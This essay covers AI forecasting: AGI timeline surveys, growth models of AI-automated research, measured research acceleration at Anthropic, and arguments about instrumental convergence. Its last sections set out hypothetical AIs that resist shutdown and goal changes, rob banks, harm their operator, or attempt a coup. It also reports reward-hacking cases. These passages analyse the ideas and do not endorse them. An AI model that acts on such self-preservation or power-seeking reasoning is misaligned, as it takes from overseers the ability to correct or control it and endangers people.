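The resolved questions did not settle the argument about extinction, because the Institute found no clear link between how accurately people answered them and how worried they were about 2100. No one's short-term record therefore supports their longest forecasts.

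### Dates for general AI

Surveys and forecasting platforms also collect predictions of when AI will match people in all areas, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran with its standing panel of experts in April and May 2026. The median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

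These dates assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the panel's median probability for that was 80%. Combining the two medians gives about a 40% chance (0.8 × 0.5) of AGI by 2050, so the date by which the panel thinks AGI is more likely than not is later than 2050. The definition is also demanding, since AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system that surpassed the best programmers and lawyers but was only average at managing staff would not qualify.

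AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveys people who have published at the main AI conferences. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues reported the answers of 2,778 of them. These respondents gave an even chance that by 2047 unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A later survey by the group moved the date to 2042.

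On Metaculus, users can update their estimates at any time, and the site gives recent ones more weight. In July 2026 the median date for "weakly general AI" was August 2028, based on about 1,800 forecasters. For the stricter "first general AI system" it was October 2032, based on about 1,900. The median for the stricter question was about 2031 at the end of 2024, moved back to about 2033 by early 2026 and then became earlier again.

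Revisions to a good forecast should go in both directions, because a forecaster who knew that she would say 2042 next time should say 2042 now. AI Impacts' date had already come forward by 13 years, from 2060 to 2047, between its 2022 and 2023 surveys. A date that keeps moving the same way suggests that respondents are slow to absorb the evidence, but two or three surveys are too few to prove it, and different people answered each time.

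### How wording changes the answer

The 2032 and 2050 forecasts answer different questions, so the gap between them doesn't necessarily show a large disagreement about AI. Metaculus's stricter question requires one system to pass a two-hour Turing test, answer examination questions in many subjects, write programs and assemble a complicated model car. It doesn't require AI to outdo the best professionals at anything. The Institute's panel ignores manual work but requires excellence in every other occupation, so a system could satisfy either definition without satisfying the other.

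AI Impacts tested the effect of wording by asking some researchers about machines that could do every task, and others about machines that could fully take over every occupation, in both cases better and more cheaply than people. In the survey that gave 2047 for tasks, the date for occupations was 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the dates should be close, yet they are 69 years apart. People also give later dates when the question names a year and asks for a probability than when it names a probability and asks for a year.

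Gordon and Helmer met the same problem at RAND in 1963, when they asked their automation panel about machine intelligence. Their first wording was vague, and at least a quarter of the answers were "never". They then asked when a machine would comprehend a standard IQ test and score above 150, and the median answer was 1995, with quartiles of 1985 and 2025. When they added that "comprehend" meant only responding to printed questions in English, the median fell to 1990 and the upper quartile to 2000. The extra round of feedback may have caused part of this change. The panel agreed more closely on the clearer question, but its median date was still decades too early.

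Readers of these surveys therefore need to check what was asked before relying on the answer. If the same researchers can answer 2047 or 2116 depending on the question, their average is a poor guide to when work will change, though repeating the same question over the years can still show whether they are becoming more or less optimistic.

### Benchmarks and consequences

The Forecasting Research Institute says in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress. If so, these experts may also be underestimating AI's effect on the world.

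In 2022 experts expected the Olympiad result in eight years, and it came in three. As a crude correction, if they are wrong by the same factor about AGI, the 24 years from 2026 to 2050 shrink to nine, which gives 2035. Superforecasters expected the Olympiad result in 13 years, and the same correction moves their 2047 forecast to about 2031. These dates are too weakly supported to use as forecasts, since they rest on one question that people remember because the result was a surprise. But an error of the size already observed could remove most of the difference between the panel and Metaculus.

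Forecasters who are wrong about AI's benchmark results can still be right about the consequences. They may underestimate how soon AI will solve hard mathematics problems but correctly expect companies to take decades to reorganise. The software figures from 2026 support this, since releases rose much less than coding activity. The panel might even make two mistakes that cancel out, by underestimating how fast test scores will rise and overestimating how much each gain will matter.

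This reply works better for growth, employment and the spread of AI through industry than for the arrival of AGI. The first three depend heavily on institutions, so poor benchmark forecasts are only weak evidence about a panel's skill at predicting them. But the panel defines AGI by what AI can do, which is much closer to what benchmarks measure. The misses therefore give more reason to doubt the 2050 date than to doubt a cautious estimate of economic growth in that year.

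Researchers could test the reply by asking the same people to forecast consequences that appear within two or three years, such as wages in jobs exposed to AI, and scoring those forecasts separately from the benchmark forecasts. If the panel predicted wages well and benchmarks badly, its critics would have less reason to shift its economic forecasts to earlier dates.

### AI systems as forecasters

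Language models can now make forecasts too. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test in which models and people give probabilities for events that have not yet happened, so models can't have seen the answers in training. In October 2025 superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.081 (lower is better), and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, had 0.101. The Institute extended the models' trend and estimated that they would match superforecasters in about November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

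Some of the questions come from forecasting platforms and are about matters such as elections and wars. A computer generates the others from data series, for example by asking whether a share price will be higher in a month. Models also compete on the platforms. In a Metaculus contest in summer 2025, a system built by the British company Mantic finished eighth among several hundred entrants.

These results cover weeks or months, and most of the questions resemble many past cases. The superforecasters' records have the same limitation, so a model that matches superforecasters on such questions might also match their 2.3% forecast for the Olympiad. But a model can answer thousands of questions for little money, including every version of a badly worded one, which would show how much the wording matters before anyone runs a survey.

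Models might also shorten the wait to score long-range forecasts. Researchers could train a model only on text written before 1990, ask it to forecast 2015 and score its answers the same day. They would have to keep later text out of the training data, and there is much less old text to learn from. Such a test would show how well the model predicted change over 25 fairly ordinary years, but it would be weaker evidence of how well a model could forecast a period in which AI itself did the research.

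## Can growth models predict what happens once AI does the research?

Economists have no data from a period in which AI did the research, but they can reason about one with a growth model, a set of equations for how research, technology and output affect one another. They fit the equations to the past and then drop an assumption, such as that only people can do research, which gives them a conditional forecast. Some of these models cover all of human history, while others cover only the last few years of AI.

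### Hanson's three modes

Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, found that three modes of exponential growth, which he calls hunting, farming and industry, describe two million years of world output well. Each mode increased output by a factor of a few hundred, and each grew about a hundred times faster than the one before. The world economy was doubling about every 15 years when he began this work, so another hundredfold increase in speed would cut the doubling time to about 55 days. At 15 years per doubling, output takes about 123 years to grow by a factor of 300, and Hanson thought in 1998 that the industrial mode had already lasted about a century. If the pattern repeats, the next mode should begin in the first half of this century.

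Hanson wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" such a change. Even that may overstate the evidence, since three modes contain only two transitions. His forecast also changed a good deal. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a message of June 1998, Hanson (1998) put the next doubling time between one month and four years, but by 2000 he was estimating it in days.

The early data are weak too. Nobody recorded what hunters produced, so the earliest output figures depend mostly on guesses about the number of hunters. The economist Brad De Long had combined standard figures for world output with older population estimates, and Hanson adjusted the result to match newer estimates of prehistoric population.

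### An infinite economy in 2047

The economist David Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, replaced the separate modes with one curve, which he fitted to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Leaving out random shocks and depreciation, his equation is

growth rate = *sy*^*B*

where *y* is world output and *s* and *B* are constants. He estimates *B* at 0.55. Each doubling of output therefore raises the growth rate by 46%, and the next doubling takes only 68% of the time. Such a series of doublings fits into a finite period, so output becomes infinite, and the median year for this is 2047.

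Roodman does not expect infinite output. He suggests reading the result as a sign that output may rise enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse if growth destroys something it depends on. He also points out that economists can explain accelerating growth more easily than the steady growth of the last two centuries.

The world economy had already fallen behind his curve when he published it. In the simplified equation, the output of an economy growing at rate *g* becomes infinite after 1/(*Bg*) years. To reach that point 28 years after 2019, the economy would have needed to grow about 6.5% in 2019. But output only doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is growth of about 3.7% a year, and at that rate the equation gives 50 years instead of 28.

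The curve also fits the past suspiciously well. Most observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions, but only about a fifth should if the model were right. One possible reason is that scholars who reconstruct ancient output fill gaps in the data with smooth lines, which would remove the shocks the model predicts.

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to world population and found that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. That day has passed, with a little over 8 billion people alive and population growing by less than 1% a year. A comment on *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman's summary of his research, explains that the forecast failed because the rule that larger populations grow faster held only until a couple of centuries ago, when people stopped having more children as their incomes rose.

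The same change may explain why economic growth stopped accelerating. For most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses this account to ask whether world output could grow by more than 30% a year, fast enough to double every 2.6 years. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* adds that steady growth since 1880 would be expected if ideas get harder to find and output no longer raises the population. AI could restore the feedback, because a company that earns more can buy more computers to run AI researchers, which don't take twenty years to raise as people do.

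Other economists doubt that technology compounds. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, find that productivity rises by a similar amount each year, not by a similar percentage, and that this rule gives better long-term forecasts. If productivity starts at 100, adding 2 points a year brings it to 200 after fifty years, while 2% growth brings it to 269. On their view, the growth rate falls as productivity rises, and AI would have to reverse this decline before growth could accelerate.

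### The research feedback equation

Long-run models leave research inside the general growth of the economy. Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, argued that the key issue for an intelligence explosion is narrower: how much extra intelligence a mind gets by reinvesting the intelligence it has. Economists can express this with a standard equation for research:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−*β*) *R*^*λ*

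Here *A* is the level of technology and *R* is research effort. The exponent *λ* measures how much extra effort helps. If *λ* is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If it is 0.5, doubling them makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast, perhaps because they duplicate one another's work. The exponent *β* measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If *β* is positive and the number of researchers stays fixed, the growth rate falls as technology advances.

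Now suppose AI does the research, and research effort rises in proportion to technology, so that *R* = *A*. The equation becomes

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1+*λ*−*β*)

and the growth rate is *A*^(*λ*−*β*). Each time technology doubles, the growth rate is multiplied by 2^(*λ*−*β*). Growth therefore speeds up if *λ*/*β* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. The table assumes that the first doubling takes one year.

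| *λ* − *β* | Each doubling takes | Time for 5 doublings | Time for 10 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.87 times as long as the last | 3.9 years | 5.8 years |
| 0 | As long as the last | 5 years | 10 years |
| −0.2 | 1.15 times as long as the last | 6.7 years | 20 years |

With 0.2, technology becomes infinite on paper after 7.7 years, as in Kurzweil's and Moravec's equations. With −0.2, growth continues indefinitely but gets slower.

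Early data would again barely distinguish the cases, since the first two doublings take 1.87 years in the accelerating case and 2.15 in the slowing one, a difference of about three months. Rapid progress wouldn't show that growth is accelerating either. If automation made research ten times faster from the start, ten doublings would take only two years even in the slowing case (−0.2).

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches similar conclusions with its own model. An AI system can enter the accelerating regime before anyone sees progress accelerate, and progress can also be rapid outside that regime. Companies that share improvements can push the whole field into the regime even if none of them would enter it alone.

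### Estimates of the returns

Estimating *λ*/*β* doesn't require knowing either exponent. If technology and research effort have both grown at steady rates, the equation implies that *λ*/*β* equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies this to AI, measuring technology by algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computing to train a model of the same ability.

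They take a 2024 estimate by researchers at Epoch AI that this efficiency triples every year, and they assume that research effort triples too, which makes *λ*/*β* equal to 1, exactly at the threshold. But a 2026 Epoch AI estimate that covers the whole training process is tenfold a year, and another group's estimate for the largest models is 2.5-fold. With the same growth in effort, *λ*/*β* could be anywhere from about 0.8 to 2.1.

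Older studies agree that past discoveries have not made new ones easy enough for progress to keep accelerating with a fixed research effort. This holds in fields from farming to semiconductors, and in the software studied by Epoch AI's Ege Erdil and colleagues and by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson. An intelligence explosion would therefore need AI to supply a growing research effort.

The simple case *R* = *A* assumes that research effort rises in full proportion to algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues split this assumption into two measurable steps, from efficiency to capability and from capability to research effort. On past data, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. If *λ*/*β* is 1, the loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points roughly double research effort, which means about 15% more effort per point.

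Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point has actually raised engineers' productivity by about 9%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers later said that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded, though Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' claim is very likely too high.

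Their conclusion that the loop is still too weak depends heavily on the estimate of algorithmic progress.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | *λ*/*β* | Extra research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1 | 15% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

With a tenfold gain, 9% would be enough. But research effort may also have grown faster than threefold recently, which would bring *λ*/*β* back down. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish such shares for every research input, because they are needed to calculate how fast effort is growing.

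### Limits on compute, data and parallel work

Max More's objection that a faster mind would still have to wait for experiments applies to AI research too, because the experiments need expensive chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's computing for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how far more thinking can make up for a shortage of chips, but their results were inconclusive.

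Better algorithms make experiments cheaper, which eases the shortage. This helps less if an algorithm shows its advantage only in a very large model. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the formula

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

where *C* is the AI's ability and *T* is the computing used to train it. If *T* is 100, raising *A* from 10 to 100 raises *C* from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising *A* further does nothing until somebody buys more chips.

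AI may also improve some parts of the work much more than others. As in Amdahl's law, if AI could improve only a step that uses half of the computing needed to train a model, efficiency could at most double. The loop could be strong enough to accelerate for a while and then fall below the threshold, a pattern Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt.

Data could be another limit. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that AI can generate its own training problems in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Most other work is much harder to check.

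Companies could try to compensate by running more AI researchers at once. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam cites experiments with groups of agents to argue that these groups finish many tasks sooner but help much less on the hardest problems. This would mean a low *λ* in the research equation. A million times as many researchers would make progress a thousand times faster if *λ* is 0.5, but only about four times faster if it is 0.1.

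As its AI earns more, a company can buy more chips and data, which can relieve some of these shortages. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in a larger model but expect it to be slower than the loop within research. Buying more chips and data also depends on people outside the company. For example, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

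### Measurements inside Anthropic and OpenAI

METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has nearly doubled in speed is the most direct evidence so far. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR also cautions that the acceleration may be limited to well-specified tasks and that Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, according to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

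METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by an OpenAI employee, cites critics who reply that Anthropic's spending on computing has grown even faster than its models' abilities. Both claims could be true, since besides training, Anthropic also spends on computing for experiments and for running the AI that helps its researchers.

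Anthropic's staff report much larger gains than METR measured. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, those who use the company's most capable unreleased model say AI makes them about 12 times as productive on average. If research effort had really risen twelvefold while progress only doubled, *λ* would be about a quarter. The gap could also arise because staff overestimate their gains, are waiting for experiments, or have done extra work that has yet to appear in finished models.

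The delay between research and finished models is a problem for Anthropic's safety policy, which has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met this threshold, based on what it expects from future models instead of what it has observed in current ones. If the company waited for benchmarks, it could decide too late, and it admits that it previously noticed an acceleration only after it had happened. But it has published too little of its forecast for outsiders to check.

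In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold in July. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private figures, but that most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. The data are too uncertain to reliably distinguish 1.97 from the threshold of 2. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, says in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that AI is speeding up the company's research but "it's hard to say exactly how much."

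Even a clear doubling would not show that the loop sustains itself. It might be a one-time gain from better tools, after which progress would continue at the new speed or slow down again.

Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, thinks the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He points out that even among research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models finished only 86% without human help. In Anthropic's data, AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of research tasks but completed none entirely on its own.

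Cunningham and colleagues' figures put the loop much closer to the threshold than Naam's do, since the required 15% is less than twice 9%. Much of the difference between the two estimates could come from the fourfold productivity gain, which Cunningham and colleagues consider exaggerated. They cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. With those gains over the same 16 index points, the loop is about 3.5 to 7 times too weak, which overlaps with Naam's range.

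All these calculations average over the recent past, but the next few models may help research more than the last few did. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises an argument for this by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In 2023 AI could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and three years later it had solved a famous open problem in mathematics. Patel thinks AI research will go the same way because persistence also works there, yielding many small, easy gains. Garicano and Imas answer that each unit of AI progress has required more resources than the last. Cunningham and colleagues find that AI's contribution per index point has been increasing, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

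### Speed without contents

A growth model can support a forecast such as "if each index point adds 20% to research effort and chips don't run short, progress will accelerate." A government can learn from this what to measure and which shortages would slow AI down. The model doesn't predict when AI will take over research, and the speed it predicts is only as reliable as the estimates of *λ*, *β* and the bottlenecks.

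Faster AI research might also have little effect on the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that produce most economic output. AI could improve rapidly at programming and mathematics but slowly at running a hospital. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, though it might later spread to other work.

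Even if output did grow explosively, the models would not describe what people or machines were producing. American output per person has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820. An economist in 1900 who extended that rate would have predicted that Americans would be about five times as rich by 2000. That forecast would have been reasonable, but it would have contained nothing about antibiotics, television or computers. Growth of 30% a year multiplies world output by nearly 14 in ten years, whether the economy is building homes and treating patients or mostly making chips to run more AI. Hanson later tried to describe a fast-growing economy based on brain emulations, but he needed assumptions about wages and competition that he could not get from his growth modes.

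## Can we predict what a mind smarter than us would do?

A growth model doesn't specify what anyone would do with the extra output. If minds more intelligent than ours end up deciding that, a forecaster has to predict their choices, and the example of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue suggests that she can't. Deep Blue played better than its own programmers. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on this problem, points out that anyone who could predict its every move could play just as well by making those moves. The programmers therefore couldn't have predicted its every move, and the same is true of anyone who faces a better player.

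A reader of Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* objected, correctly, that one could in principle work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper. But Deep Blue examined up to about 200 million positions a second. Someone checking one position a second by hand would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its work at that speed.

### Predicting the result without the moves

Yudkowsky argues that we can often predict where a series of choices will end without predicting any of the choices. In *Belief in Intelligence*, he imagines Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, playing a lesser grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves, and he would guess that either man's next move will be the one that looks best to Yudkowsky. But he expects Kasparov to win, and a draw or a win for Mr. G would prove him wrong.

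He compares this with a friend driving him to the airport in a city he doesn't know. He can't predict whether the car will turn left or right at the next junction, but he is fairly confident it will reach the airport because his friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the roads.

*Vingean uncertainty* uses an imaginary machine to show how an observer can expect a chess program to win without being able to predict its moves. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, and an observer with no idea which it will choose gives each a 5% chance. The imaginary machine, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using the observer's probabilities. On every turn, he has the same expectations about each machine's next move, but he expects Deep Blue to win the game and RandomBlue to lose it. If Deep Blue makes a surprising move, it is probably better than he realised, whereas a surprising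 move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder. His expectations can differ only because he can't calculate where each sequence of moves leads.

One reader of Yudkowsky's essay doubted that intelligence has much to do with our ability to predict an outcome without predicting the actions that lead to it. If he sets a thermostat to 20°C, he can predict the temperature of the room but not when the heating will come on. The correction is fair, because such predictions work for any system that chooses its actions by their effect on the outcome and is good enough at this to overcome any obstacles. We knew from Kasparov's past games that he was good enough, and the rules of chess define winning. A superintelligence that doesn't exist yet has no track record, and we have no rules that define its goal.

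### Tracks and a colonisation wave

In his 1998 reply to Vinge, Bostrom tried to predict a superintelligence's goal as well. He thought people should be able to influence what the first superintelligences value, since people will either create them or become them. The superintelligences' technology would then let them reshape the world to match those values. A forecaster would only need to work out which values the most influential people were likely to hold at the time. Each value defines an attractor, Bostrom's term for a state of the world that contains as much as possible of what the value favours. Under his track hypothesis, the future has a fairly small number of tracks, and events on any one of them continue until they reach its attractor.

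If this is right, it reduces a wide range of futures to a short list, provided we can describe the values precisely. For example, builders who want to maximise total happiness will turn all the matter within reach into as many happy minds as it can support, while builders who want to maximise average happiness might need only one extremely happy mind. The hypothesis also assumes that one value wins outright and that its holders always want more of it, whereas most people value many things and are content with a moderate amount of each.

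Bostrom also assumed that the builders would make no serious mistake. He found a superintelligence devoted to turning the universe into park benches implausible only because it was hard to imagine why anybody would build one. By the time he wrote *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), he thought it was probably easier to build a superintelligence that cares only about calculating the decimals of pi than one that values human welfare. He also defended the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If he is right, we can't assume that a brilliant mind will be kind. But the thesis covers only which combinations are possible, so we can't use it to work out which goals are likely.

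His other 1998 prediction depends much less on the superintelligence's goal. He expected it to start a wave of colonisation that would spread in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. At half the speed of light, the wave would reach the nearest star in under nine years and the far side of our galaxy in roughly 150,000. In 2012 he explained why almost any goal would lead to this kind of expansion. With probes that can build copies of themselves, expansion takes very few resources, because the mind needs only one successful launch and the copies can colonise everything else. Even a mind that cared only about its home planet could use distant matter to build defences, or computers to plan how best to use the planet. Bostrom allows that a mind might stay at home if it lacked such probes or found the neighbouring stars already taken.

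We have some evidence on whether a superintelligence would expand through space. The galaxy is more than ten billion years old, so older civilisations have had time to cross it thousands of times, but astronomers have seen no sign of one. Vinge suggested that aliens might be too strange for us to interact with. Bostrom disagreed, because he expects a superintelligence to expand. If he is right, the lack of any sign suggests that few civilisations near us, if any, have ever reached superintelligence. But we would also see no sign of them if advanced minds usually chose not to expand.

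### How a chess robot comes to rob banks

The argument about probes is a special case of one that the AI researcher Steve Omohundro had made earlier. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that an AI with a harmless goal may still cause harm unless people design it carefully. His example is a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, follows that goal through to the means it would favour:

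1. The robot takes whatever action gives it the highest expected number of wins.
2. An unplugged robot wins nothing, so it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it.
3. If someone altered it to play draughts as well, it would play less chess, so it has a reason to resist the change.
4. Extra computing power and money for chess tutors would help it win, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks.
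5. A better search algorithm takes effort once and helps in every later game, so it has a reason to improve its own programs.
6. Nothing in its goal counts against hurting anyone. If the roboticist keeps trying to unplug it, it has a reason to stop him permanently.

An example with invented numbers shows how strong the second reason could be. If there is a 1% chance each day that someone will unplug the robot, it will last 100 days on average, and at ten wins a day it will win about 1,000 games. Cutting the risk to 0.1% raises this to about 10,000. If the robot spent ten days protecting itself, it would give up only 100 wins to gain about 9,000. But it could also lower the risk by being such pleasant company that nobody wants to unplug it. We can predict from this argument that the robot will try to stay plugged in, but whether it uses charm or violence depends on which works better.

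Omohundro calls these tendencies drives because an agent will act on them unless something explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom finds the word misleading. He points out that people with very different aims all file tax returns to stay out of trouble, but nobody has a drive to file one. He prefers the term "instrumental convergence" for the claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same means. The five means he lists are survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

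He gives exceptions to most of them. A program that can copy itself needn't preserve any one copy. An agent might change its own goals so that others can trust it to keep a bargain. It might also do without much intelligence if it has good advisers. Intelligence can also stop being useful, as it does for the young sea squirt, which swims until it finds a rock, attaches itself for life and then digests part of its own brain.

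Even an agent with a modest goal may keep using resources after reaching it. Bostrom imagines an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check that there are 32, and then check again. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but the agent will continue as long as checking has no downside and it has nothing better to do. A designer could prevent this by penalizing effort.

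Bostrom thinks this way of predicting becomes more useful as the agent becomes more intelligent, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice which means would help it. If so, greater intelligence makes some behaviour easier to foresee, contrary to Vinge's goldfish analogy. But Bostrom adds that a superintelligence could pursue these means in ways that would never occur to us, perhaps using physics nobody has discovered, so we might correctly predict that it will gather more energy without knowing how.

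### Must an intelligent agent maximise something?

In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) writes that his nine-year-old nephew easily follows the argument that AIs would develop basic drives, though some adults at his lectures objected angrily. Armstrong and colleagues consider a weak version of the argument, that an AI could develop such drives, nearly certain. The strong version, that most AIs would develop them, needs further assumptions, including that a capable AI will have coherent goals and pursue them relentlessly.

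People seem to be counterexamples. Many turn down powerful careers, and some deliberately avoid becoming more rational. The Puritan minister John Cotton, for example, wrote that learning makes a person fitter to serve Satan. Defenders of the strong version must therefore hold that either superintelligent AIs would have different motives from these people, or these people would develop the drives if they became superintelligent.

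Omohundro expects AIs to become more coherent because incoherent agents can be exploited. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to milk and milk to tea might pay a penny for each swap and keep swapping until the money ran out. Armstrong and colleagues answer that this rarely happens in practice. People buy pointless extended warranties, but they don't usually fall for the same trick repeatedly. An agent might also have a good reason not to become a strict maximiser. A maximiser sacrifices anything its formula leaves out, and the agent can't be sure the formula includes everything it cares about.

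In Omohundro's defence, some of his conclusions require an agent to be only slightly coherent. An agent that wants to bring about some future outcome has a reason to avoid being switched off once it notices that this would stop it. People are far from perfect maximisers, but most of them still look before crossing the road. This argument supports self-preservation but not colonising the universe, which makes sense only for an agent that always wants more.

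Armstrong and colleagues also think the argument could be useful even if it is wrong about most real AIs. Omohundro's account can describe a simplified agent, just as supply and demand curves describe simplified buyers and sellers. The designers of a real AI could then explain how it differs from the simplified agent and whether the differences make it safer.

### Goals drawn at random

In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow grants that a superintelligent agent has coherent goals but assumes we know nothing about them. He imagines an agent called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random, and asks whether she would still favour some choices over others. He finds that she would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve her desires and give her more choices later, but finds no general bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list.

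These biases can be weak or strong. Suppose the value Sia places on each outcome is a random number between 0 and 1. She can have one of two outcomes for certain or toss a coin between two others. She will pick the coin toss 29% of the time, only a little less than the one-third we would expect without any bias. But if she has to choose between one fixed outcome and the freedom to choose later among *n* others, she will prefer the freedom with probability

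*n* / (*n* + 1)

which is 67% for two outcomes and 99% for ninety-nine. If switching Sia off leads to one outcome, and leaving her on lets her choose among ninety-nine, almost any random goal will make her want to stay on.

That result depends on how we count outcomes. If the ninety-nine differ only in ways that Sia doesn't care about, they count as one, and the bias disappears. The best reply to Gallow is that real goals won't be random. Companies build AI systems to do long and valuable jobs, and nearly all such jobs go better if the system keeps running and has plenty of resources. This is a good reply, but anyone who makes it is relying on some knowledge of the goals, and so has given up the idea that we can predict the means without knowing anything about the goals.

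Power might still be a safer prediction than any particular resource, since it is useful almost by definition. Tarsney (2025) defends a version of this claim in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He too starts from random goals, with no outcome favoured in advance and none ruled out, and proves that power in several senses is a convergent means. But he also proves that we can't always tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing something about what it wants.

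It is hard to predict what an AI will do without knowing what kind of goal it has. Suppose an AI can either choose between two outcomes or attempt a coup with a 50% chance of success. If the coup succeeds, it can choose any of ten outcomes, including the original two. If the coup fails, people switch the AI off, which is one of the other eight. If the AI wants one particular outcome and is indifferent to the rest, then in eight cases out of ten that outcome is not among the original two, so the AI gains by attempting the coup. If it only wants to avoid one particular outcome, it never gains from the coup, and it has something to lose if that outcome is being switched off.

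The difference matters less as the coup becomes more likely to succeed. An AI that was certain to win could still choose any outcome that was already available to it, so it would never end up worse off, whatever it wanted. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. People worry most about such agents, but they may be rare, especially if many agents of similar strength exist.

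### How much power, and at what cost?

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) challenges an assumption about which goals are likely. He thinks the usual argument conflates three claims: that certain means would help an agent achieve its goals, that many intelligent agents would pursue those means, and that they would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. The prediction of catastrophe needs the third claim. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his own goals, but he says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare.

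He accepts that AIs will probably have slightly wrong goals. An AI that cared a little too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but it would be very unlikely to overthrow anyone over it. An AI would cause a catastrophe only if it cared far too little about harming people, or cared so much about something else that it outweighed the harm.

The second possibility depends on whether there is a limit to how much value the AI can gain from its goal. Say an AI gains one unit of value from each paperclip and counts the end of human control as a loss of a trillion units. Anything over a trillion paperclips would outweigh that loss, and a trillion one-gram paperclips weigh a million tonnes, which is less than the world's steel output for one day. But if the AI gains value only from the first million paperclips, no number of them could outweigh the loss.

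Thorstad doubts that training will produce such extreme goals. In one standard warning, the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines an AI told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, which gives everyone alive tumours so that it can run more trials. When Thorstad put the case to OpenAI's GPT-4o, it refused and responded that a cure is meant to save lives and prevent suffering. He concedes that training has gone wrong in smaller ways. One system learned to collect keys in a game that rewarded it for opening chests, and another, rewarded when no tomatoes looked dry, put a bucket over its head. But he thinks many of these cases depend on very simple systems, and he expects such mistakes to become rarer as AIs learn from a wider range of situations.

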